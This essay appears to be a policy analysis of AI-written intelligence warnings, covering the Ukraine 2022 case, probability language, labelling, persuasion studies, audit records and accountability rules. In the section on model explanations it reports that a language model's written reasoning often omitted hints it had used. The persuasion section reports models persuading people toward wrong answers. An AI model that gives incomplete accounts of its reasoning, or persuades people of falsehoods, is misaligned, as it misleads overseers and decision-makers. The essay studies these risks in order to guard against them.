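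Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening before the invasion and had to escape by road. He later said that two weeks before the invasion his service had been confident of a large attack, and that people had dismissed its warnings as scaremongering. German academics and think-tank researchers had also been publishing warnings since November that required no secret sources, but some of them recalled that officials showed little interest in discussing a full invasion.

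President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine played down the danger because he reportedly believed that Russia was bluffing and because he feared that public alarm would damage the economy and make people flee. In January he asked Biden to calm the messaging. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the Donbas region, where fighting had continued since 2014, and thought the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. Ukraine therefore suffered tactical surprise near its capital despite having strategic warning.

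These doubts called for different responses. The French needed evidence about how Putin saw the costs, and the Germans could have used more information about the sources. Zelensky needed a warning he could act on without starting a panic. A language model can quickly adapt an assessment for each reader. But every version has to give the same probability and the same evidence against the judgement, or the agency will be telling each government what it is most willing to believe.

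### Iraq and the decision to publish

In 2003 an American secretary of state presented secret intelligence to the Security Council to justify invading Iraq, and much of it was wrong. Blinken acknowledged that history when he spoke there in 2022. "I am here today not to start a war, but to prevent one," he said, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State Blinken at U.N. says he wants to prevent war*.

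It is hard to tell how much Iraq contributed to European doubts. Some observers think it made the French distrust American and British claims. But most of the French officials in charge in 2022 had not held power in 2003, and France had since worked closely with both countries against terrorism. Burkhard attributed the French doubts to the harm an invasion would do to Russia, not to America's record. Some German officials did treat the American disclosures with caution because they did not know the sources. They might have done so without Iraq, but it made their caution easier to justify.

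Publishing the intelligence did not stop the invasion. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* cites Holmgren's (2024) conclusion that the disclosures undermined Russia's justifications and strengthened Western support for Ukraine. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, also credits selected disclosures with helping to hold NATO together. The invasion must also have done a great deal to unite Western governments, and nobody can separate the two effects precisely. The effect on Russia's justifications is easier to see, because Blinken had predicted that Moscow would invent a pretext, so audiences were ready to doubt whatever it offered.

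The warnings were also unusually easy to check. OPB noted that people outside government could independently find much of what officials released about the troops, and commercial satellite companies were publishing pictures of the build-up. The public could not check claims about Putin's intentions this way, but being right about the troops made the American government more credible.

*Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the risks of publishing intelligence as a warning. Publication can expose sources, and frequent warnings can start to sound like the boy who cried wolf, a comparison critics were already making before the invasion. If Putin had called off the attack, perhaps because of the disclosures, those critics would have appeared to be right. After the invasion, American officials also released some claims they were much less confident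 in. An agency that often releases such claims will lose the credibility it needs for the next serious warning.

### Words or numbers

In 1951 American intelligence estimated that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent later recalled telling a State Department official that he had meant about a 65 percent chance of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what probability they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

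Intelligence agencies now attach ranges to their words. The American scale is in Directive 203, and the British one is called the Probability Yardstick.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
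| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The two scales differ slightly. An American analyst can call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British colleague would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying. The British scale also leaves gaps between its bands, so a 7% chance has no term.

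A scale does not help readers who ignore it. In an experiment published in 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested how 924 people interpreted the American terms. Without guidance, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised the match to 66%. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, made little difference. The participants were not officials, but a busy minister is probably no more likely to open a table.

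Even a reader who knows the scale can draw the wrong conclusion from a word. In the earlier embassy example, the ambassador should send families home when the chance of a coup is above 5%. That range includes the whole "very unlikely" band on the American scale, but few people would send families home after hearing that a coup is very unlikely. The threshold for closing the embassy is 40%, which falls inside the "unlikely" band, so an ambassador who hears only that a coup is unlikely can't tell whether to close it.

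The best format for most warnings is a probability word followed by its numerical range, or by a narrower range if the evidence supports one. Analysts sometimes object that numbers make a guess look like a measurement, but giving a range avoids much of this problem, as does explaining where the number came from. An agency can easily enforce this format in machine-generated assessments with a simple program that rejects any draft containing "likely" without a number.

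### Confidence, signposts and deadlines

Likelihood is the chance that the event will happen, while confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. Two assessments can both put the chance of an attack at 60%, one based on several independent sources and the other on a single agent who might be lying. The first estimate will probably stay near 60% tomorrow, but one conversation with the agent could move the second to 20% or 90%. If waiting a day would do little harm, the official should wait in the second case.

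Readers easily confuse likelihood with confidence, since "high confidence" can sound like "high probability", so Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. British analysts state confidence separately, using an Analytical Confidence Rating.

An assessment should also name the evidence that would change it. This is the last step of Heuer's method, and it is especially useful when the reader disagrees. In January 2022, someone could have asked the French analysts what they would expect to see if Putin was not bluffing. One good answer was medical supplies, because an army that is bluffing has much less need for stocks of blood. American officials were watching for blood supplies and saw them arrive.

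Finally, officials need to know how long they have to decide. Their deadline is the earliest plausible date of the attack minus the time the precaution takes. If an attack could come in ten days and evacuating families takes seven, the ambassador has three days to decide. A forecast of an attack "within the next month" is accurate but doesn't give the ambassador this deadline. Naming a single date, as Biden did, gives a clear deadline but makes the warning look false if no attack comes that day.

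A short warning about the imaginary countries A and B could include all of this:

> A is likely (55–80%) to attack B within the next month. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Satellite images confirm the troop movements, but only one source has reported A's intentions. We would lower the estimate if the field hospitals left the border, and raise it if A closed its airspace. A could attack in ten days. Evacuating families takes seven days, so you need to decide within three.

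A language model can write that paragraph in seconds, but the confidence level and deadline it includes may have no basis. The checker should also trace these to a source, for example by asking the embassy whether an evacuation takes seven days.

### A label for machine-generated reports

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) puts a standard frame around its AI-generated products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said readers can tell from the label that what they are looking at "has not been touched by human hands".

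The label also includes a grid showing which steps a machine carried out. It separates exploitation (working out what an image shows) from dissemination (sending the result to readers). The agency's software fills in the grid for each product. The NGA has not released a picture of the label or its full wording.

Whitworth's reason was that military commanders, the defense secretary and the president should know how a machine contributed, so that they can judge the product, ask more questions and understand the risk. He also said that a person may need to double-check a model's work in areas such as targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. On that view, the reader of a warning labelled as entirely machine-generated should ask whether anyone has checked it.

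The grid is much more useful than a general statement that AI contributed. A machine that only forwarded an analyst's report adds little risk of a wrong judgement, but one that identified the missile launchers could have mistaken fuel trucks for them. However, the features Whitworth described do not include the machine's error rate. The NGA accredits its models under a separate programme, and Whitworth (2025) announced the first two accreditations in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. It is unclear whether the labelled products come only from accredited models.

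An assessment written by a language model needs a longer grid, because the model may have chosen the sources, estimated the probability and written the text. The label should also give the system's past error rate on similar tasks and the phone number of someone who can answer questions about the judgement.

### What British officials wanted to know

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed public evidence on how senior officials react to AI in intelligence. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute did the study for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts, assessment staff and other government officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials were given invented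 results from an AI system and had to respond to a threat to an election.

The officials were much more sceptical of the AI results than they would normally be of other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain why it had happened. They thought its results could justify an investigation but not, on their own, drastic action. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted confirmation from other sources.

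The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who understood AI led the conversation, which left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing "so little about AI" that they did not feel able to decide. A warning could fail in the same way at a real meeting if the officials with authority to act are too embarrassed to ask a basic question.

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the information in layers. The main assessment should be clear to someone with no technical training, with details of the system's performance available on request. Before important meetings, experts should offer short briefings on the system's limits. Analysts would combine measures of the system's accuracy and consistency into one confidence rating to help them choose the probability term and the confidence statement. A single rating would be convenient for a minister, but it can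 hide the fact that a system that is very accurate in general is poor at the particular task. The layer below should therefore give the result for that task.

The interviewees wanted readers to be told about AI's role when a conclusion would fail without the AI result, but not every time AI played a part. Mentioning a program that only helped an analyst find a second source, for example, could distract the reader. The rule is sensible, though agencies would need to apply it consistently.

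The exercise was small, and the participants knew that researchers were watching. It took place no later than January 2024 and used an imaginary classification program. Officials who have since used language models every day may be less cautious. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less reassurance as AI became familiar, which could happen whether or not that was justified.

### Whether labels change trust

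Experiments with the public suggest that AI labels have limited and sometimes unhelpful effects. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans.

Labels may not weaken an argument, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In an experiment described in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), about 91% of the people who talked to an AI system realized what it was without a label. It still changed their answers more than human persuaders changed other people's.

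None of these experiments involved officials reading intelligence, but they suggest a weakness in any label that identifies only the author. If a label lowers readers' trust in correct and incorrect warnings equally, it does not help them tell the two apart. A measured error rate, or a note that two sources are copies of each other, gives readers a better reason to trust one warning more than another.

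### Officials who ask the machine themselves

An official no longer has to wait for an agency's assessment. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes that political and military leaders can now buy AI-enabled analysis from a growing number of companies, and that almost anyone with a credit card can buy satellite images and intercepted signals. It warns that these leaders may start to bypass intelligence agencies. They may also be impressed by high-quality graphics that make the analysis look more certain than the evidence supports.

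A minister with direct access to a model can ask it at midnight what a battalion is, without embarrassment, and get a clear answer. A commercial service may also report something the agency has missed, and give the minister a way to challenge an official view that has become fixed.

The official also loses an analyst who can do more than answer the question. If a minister had asked in early 2022 how far Russia would advance in the Donbas, a good analyst could have replied that the forces near Kyiv were a greater worry. Today's models can also challenge a question, but only if they have the relevant evidence. The best source on Russian intentions may be too sensitive to enter the system. An analyst may know this, but a model that was not given the source cannot warn the minister that it is missing.

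An analyst can also notice when the official has misunderstood. If a minister hears "unlikely" and says, "Good, we can leave it until spring", the analyst can explain that the chance is 40% and that the roads may close in February. The analyst can also ring back the next morning with new evidence. A model can follow up like this only if someone has set it up to follow events and contact the minister, and has allowed it to interrupt.

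Private questions also leave the rest of the government uninformed. The defence and foreign ministers may ask about the same border in different words, receive different probabilities and arrive at a meeting believing they have read the same intelligence.

Officials will probably use AI assistants even if agencies advise against it, so an agency should offer a good one. It could answer questions about an approved assessment, cite the passages it uses and always give the agreed probability. When the answer is not in the assessment, the assistant would contact the analyst on duty instead of guessing. The agency could also read the questions to learn which parts of its warnings officials had misunderstood. Ministers might not want analysts to see every question they ask, so the agency would have to settle that with them first.

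### Being convinced is not evidence

In four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

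AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed but did not close the gap. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

AI probably did better because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters.

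The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05).

Schoenegger and colleagues tested more directly whether persuasion leads people towards the truth. They gave Americans a quiz in which a persuader argued for the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer to the others. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, raised that to 82% when it argued for right answers and cut it to 55% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising the score to 78% and cutting it to 62%.

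Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, but agreeing with it was weaker evidence of being right. People ended up agreeing with Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a likelihood ratio of 89/46, or about 1.9. For human persuaders the figures were 85% and 35%, a ratio of about 2.4. Since the persuader was equally likely to be arguing for either answer, someone who agreed with Claude had about a 66% chance of being right, compared with 71% for someone who agreed with a person. For questions about the future, the researchers counted the recent trend as the right answer.

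These experiments used members of the public, who may know less about their subjects than officials do. AI's effect on opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. But an official who has to decide within days whether to order an evacuation will have acted long before then.

An agency should aim to help officials understand a judgement and its weaknesses, even if fewer of them agree with it, rather than make its warnings as persuasive as possible. A more convincing warning in January 2022 might have led Paris and Berlin to prepare sooner. But the same persuasive skill would also have made the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq more convincing, and the agency would have had no way of knowing which judgement was wrong.

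An agency can test a new style of writing assessments before adopting it. It could take old assessments of known accuracy, remove the details that would identify them, and write each one in two styles. Officials would read one version and estimate the probability that its judgement is correct. The better style makes them believe the sound assessments more and the flawed ones less. If a style raises belief in both equally, it is only more persuasive. The agency could also ask readers to name the main source, the strongest evidence against the judgement and the deadline for a decision. A reader who is convinced but cannot answer those questions has little basis for acting on the warning.

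The experiments also support keeping warnings short. A model can easily add 30 true but minor facts to an assessment, which would make it more convincing without making the judgement more likely to be right. A reviewer would also have 30 more claims to check before the deadline for acting. The main text should contain only the few claims that the conclusion depends on, and the rest can go in an annex for officials who want to read further.

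## Keeping the record and answering for mistakes

After a warning, people want to know whether it was right and, if it was wrong, who should answer for it. The outcome alone is a poor guide to either question, because a sound warning can lead to a precaution that prevents the attack, and a careless forecast can come true by luck. A fair judgment depends on the records the agency kept at the time, and AI systems make it possible to keep far more than analysts could record in their notebooks.

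### When a warning prevents the event

Suppose an agency issues 100 warnings, each giving a 60% chance of an attack. If nobody acted on them, 60 attacks would follow, so the agency is perfectly calibrated. But governments act on every warning and deter half of the attackers, so only 30 attacks take place. The agency looks badly overconfident. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.30, and it would have scored 0.21 by saying 30% each time. An agency reviewed on these scores would learn to understate a danger whenever officials were likely to act on its warning.

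Nobody can tell from the outcomes whether this agency is accurate or exaggerates. If the true chance of an attack had been 30% all along and the precautions had deterred nobody, 30 attacks would also have followed. A poor forecaster therefore always has an excuse. The KGB could have claimed that its own vigilance was why the United States never launched the first strike that RYAN was meant to detect, and no later event could have proved it wrong.

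The problem is smaller when a precaution only protects people. Flying embassy families home does not make a coup less likely, so a reviewer can score coup warnings in the usual way. Calling up reserves or publishing intelligence may change the attacker's mind, so the agency should record two probabilities beforehand, such as 60% if the government does nothing and 30% if it sends troops to the border. Across the cases in which the agency gave that 30% forecast and the government sent troops, attacks should follow about 30% of the time. Some individual warnings can't be judged right or wrong unless captured orders, defectors or opened archives later reveal what the attacker had planned.

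### Why missed signs look obvious afterwards

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes how likely people think it was. Participants read about a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Knowing the outcome multiplied the odds by about 2.6, as much as a useful piece of evidence would. Groups told that the war had ended differently also tended to rate the ending they were given as more likely. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, but they still rated it as more likely than did people who had not been told.

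People also misremember their own forecasts, which makes this worse. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

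Members of an inquiry into a surprise attack know that it happened, so the reports that pointed to it stand out, as Wohlstetter observed of Pearl Harbor. Witnesses may sincerely misremember how worried they were. Hindsight also distorts how people judge false alarms, because a warning of a 40% chance of attack within a month can look hysterical once the month has passed quietly.

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had more success by asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened. Hiding the outcome from reviewers would work better still, but they will already know about a famous war. If an agency has kept a language model whose training ended before the attack, reviewers can give it the original file and ask for the probability of an attack. The model has its own faults, but the outcome can't influence its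 estimate.

### What a fair review compares

Reviewers need the forecast exactly as the analyst or machine first made it. The Cipher Brief's essay on replacing the intelligence cycle proposes recording each judgement as structured data and never revising it, so that reviewers can score it and trace a mistake to a particular source or assumption. The writers build such systems and acknowledge that they have not yet proved the method over a long period.

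The forecast also has to be clear enough to check. In Directive 203, ODNI tells analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, partly so someone can later assess their accuracy. "Tensions may rise in the coming months" fails this test because almost no outcome could show it was wrong.

The evidence file should show when each report arrived and who could read it. A report that reached the agency at noon cannot count against a forecast made at nine. One that sat unread in another office counts against the agency, but not against an analyst who had no access to it.

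Inquiries usually start with a disaster and work backwards. To judge whether analysts were wrong to ignore a sign before a coup, a reviewer also needs the files from quiet months, which show how often the same sign appeared when no coup followed.

The reviewer also needs the warnings that the agency never issued, including drafts that a manager stopped and alerts that fell just below the threshold. An agency that issues one correct warning and misses four attacks has a perfect record if the reviewer counts only issued warnings. Recording a probability every week for each country on the watch list solves much of this problem, because the reviewer can then score a forecast even when the agency issued no warning. The reviewer needs a separate record of events that surprised the government to cover dangers that were on no list.

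Finally, the reviewer has to separate bad judgement from bad luck. If an agency gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, one should happen on average. If four happen, luck is a poor explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see four or more only about 1.6% of the time.

A single case needs a different test. Suppose the agency gave an attack a 10% chance, and it happened. Five experienced analysts from elsewhere could read the original file without seeing the agency's conclusion. If they estimate between 5% and 15%, the agency's judgement was reasonable. If they all estimate about 50%, it was probably poor. Reviewers should test successes in the same way, because an agency that was right for bad reasons may be wrong next time.

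### What to save from a machine-generated assessment

In the Birmingham police case, nobody could establish how one false figure arose, partly because an officer had thrown away the notes of a call. A computer can automatically record every step of a machine-generated assessment if someone configures it to do so.

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether an update came before the error |
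| Standing instructions and the request | Whether the wording favoured one answer |
| Searches, documents retrieved and files the system could not open | Whether the model lacked the evidence or misread it |
| Every draft and probability | Whether someone kept asking until they got the answer they wanted |
| Human changes, with names, times and reasons | Whether a person introduced the mistake or removed a correct warning |
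| Who received the assessment, and when | Whether it arrived in time for anyone to act |

People can easily lose track of what the model did not see. According to ExecutiveBiz, Daniel Suitor, who works for the AI company Legion Intelligence, gives the example of an analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI system. The analyst knows what was left out, but the reviewer does not. Suitor also wants the record to show what the AI system proposed and which parts the analyst accepted or rejected.

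American agencies already have some rules for this. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information, which also covers AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. Analysts have to describe an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its output. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes an example from the standard that includes the platform's name and the full prompt. Pangea Research notes that output can also change with the model version or the system's instructions, so a reviewer could not repeat the work from those two details alone.

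According to Pangea Research, the standard also requires agencies to preserve fast-changing sources that shaped the conclusions for at least a year after the assessment comes out. That minimum is too short for strategic warning, because the evidence for a three-year forecast needs to be kept for at least three years, plus the time a review takes.

Storage is cheap. If each record took five megabytes, 2,000 assessments a day would fill about 3.7 terabytes in a year, which fits on one hard drive. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a complete record brings together sensitive sources that agencies normally keep apart. An agency can leave the documents where they are and save a reference to each one, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

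### Why the same request gives different answers

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose after the words "An attack this month is" the model gives "unlikely" a 70% chance and "likely" 30%. About three runs in ten will continue with "likely". The rest of the text depends on which word was picked, so the two versions may emphasize different evidence and recommend different precautions.

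An engineer can set the program always to choose the most probable piece, but small differences may remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result. The order can depend on how many other requests the computer is handling. If two pieces are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. A model update or a newly arrived document can also change the answer.

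A reviewer should therefore repeat the request many times. If 45 out of 50 runs produce the same mistake, the fault probably lies in the model, its instructions or the evidence. If only two runs do, the agency was unlucky to get that version. But at that 4% rate, an agency producing 2,000 assessments a day would still see the mistake about 80 times daily.

These repeated runs can make a model easier to review than a person, because a reviewer can remove one document or instruction and measure how much the model's probability estimate changes. Nobody can test in the same way what Zeira's analysts would have concluded on 5 October 1973 without their belief about Egyptian air power.

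This works only if the agency can still run the same model. Suppliers retire old models, so an agency should keep a copy or secure the right to use one. The U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires guidelines on how to audit models, when to retrain or retire them, and how to track the effects on connected systems. Since December 2025, U.S. law has also required the head of each intelligence agency to track how well the agency's AI systems perform.

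### What a model's explanation is worth

Asking a model why it reached a conclusion is quicker than running it 50 times, but, as Thorne warned, the explanation may have little connection to how the model got there. The Cipher Brief gives this as its reason for leaving judgements to people.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is informative because the answer can depend on it, but it may leave out something important. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, a remark about what an official hopes to hear could influence an assessment without appearing in the written reasoning.

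People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their reasons, and reviewers still question them. A reviewer can treat a model's explanation as a list of claims to test. If the model attributes its 60% estimate to a report that blood supplies have arrived, the reviewer can delete that report and run the request again. If the estimate stays at 60%, the report did not decide the result.

### Who answers under American rules

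The intelligence reform law of 2004 put one person or office in charge of analytic integrity. *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*, the current text in the U.S. Code, bars whoever holds this role from helping to produce any particular assessment. They must regularly review finished work and should check it for several things that Directive 203 also requires, such as good sourcing and a proper statement of uncertainty. The law covers machine-generated assessments because it applies to all finished intelligence. It makes someone responsible for the system of analysis but does not assign responsibility for particular mistakes.

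In December 2025 Congress dropped the requirement for annual briefings on these reviews and added a yearly survey of staff about analytic objectivity. Directive 203 still requires ODNI to prepare its findings for Congress. Until December 2027 the director must also send Congress an annual report listing the assessments that prompted complaints to ODNI's ombuds.

Surveys and complaints depend on people noticing problems. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, for example, the CIA's ombudsman investigates complaints of bias or politicization from the agency's own staff. A model given slanted instructions will not report them, so these safeguards will weaken as AI systems write more of the assessments, unless people look for the slant themselves.

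ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), deals with responsibility more directly, stating that intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. Staff must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. Agencies must audit their AI systems, register their models and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. They must also have a process for identifying who is accountable for an inaccurate output. Recipients must be able to tell, for instance from a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced what they are reading.

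Directive 505 lets an agency withhold the notice about AI for operational or security reasons, so an official could lawfully receive an unlabelled machine-generated assessment. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that staff lawfully use on the same terms as everyone else, though an analyst who took a false claim from one would still have to meet Directive 203. Directive 505 also makes staff responsible as a group, so it leaves open whether the analyst, the manager or the agency's chief AI officer should answer for a given mistake.

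The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that those uses respect civil liberties and privacy law, and do not involve censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the memorandum of offering "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum has no rule about written assessments or who answers for a wrong one, but it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help a reviewer establish which model wrote an assessment.

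The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 memorandum on AI and its "associated guidance". Directive 505 relied on the 2024 memorandum for its rules on risk but also rests on statutes, so it is unclear whether the directive counts as associated guidance. The White House ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days and told agencies to bring their other rules into line. Agencies could therefore strengthen or weaken the rule that staff answer for analysis that uses AI.

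### British rules

Britain has no statute like the American law of 2004. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post in the Cabinet Office, sets standards for analysts. The Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials and agency heads, takes collective responsibility for the national assessments it approves. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine the agencies' work afterwards. When Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2004, he found serious weaknesses but treated them as collective failures and blamed no individual.

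British guidance on AI is more general than Directive 505. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, requires senior officers to take responsibility for the ministry's use of AI. Neither document is specific to intelligence assessments.

The police watchdog's investigation of the Birmingham case covers both a staff member and the former chief constable, which shows that people at several levels can be blamed at once.

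### Whether one person should answer

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) argues that the human analyst must remain responsible, and proposes writing this into Directive 203. Analysts who use generative AI would have to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

When a named person answers for each assessment, the official has someone to question before acting. That person also has a strong reason to look for mistakes before the official sees them. If nobody is named, the analyst can blame the model, the agency can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the agency's instructions, so none of them has much reason to prevent the next mistake.

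But putting someone's name on an assessment does not give them the means to check it. Suppose an analyst has to approve 40 assessments in an eight-hour day, which leaves 12 minutes for each, when a proper check takes 45. If one of them leads to a needless evacuation, she will take the blame, even though her managers chose the workload. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

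McMahon recognizes part of the difficulty, noting that AI may have sorted or summarized the material before it reached the analyst, who may not know this. He also cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own.

An agency could instead make each person responsible for what they control. The analyst would answer for the checks she had the time and access to make, her manager for giving her enough time, and the chief AI officer for the choice of model. The official who received the warning would answer for what they did with it. This is fairer, but it can split the blame into small shares and leave nobody responsible for the judgement as a whole.

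One person should still sign each assessment that an analyst reviews, and that person must be free to refuse. An agency can check this freedom by counting the drafts an analyst sends back. If 4% of drafts contain a serious mistake and she finds three-quarters of them, she should send back about 15 in every 500. If she sends back none, she is probably not checking properly or does not feel able to refuse.

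When an agency releases assessments that nobody has checked, the senior manager who decided to skip review should answer for them, because no analyst can reasonably sign them. The manager cannot vouch for every sentence, but can answer for the system's measured error rate, the subjects it covers and the decision to keep using it. Each assessment should carry the manager's name and a note that no analyst has checked the text. A manager unwilling to sign an unchecked warning about war should pay for someone to review it.

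Analysts who expect punishment for every mistake have a reason to write less down. American aviation has a partial solution to a similar problem, which is to usually waive the fine or suspension for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA. An intelligence agency could likewise use honest, recorded misjudgements for training and punish only people who skip required checks, hide evidence or alter the record.
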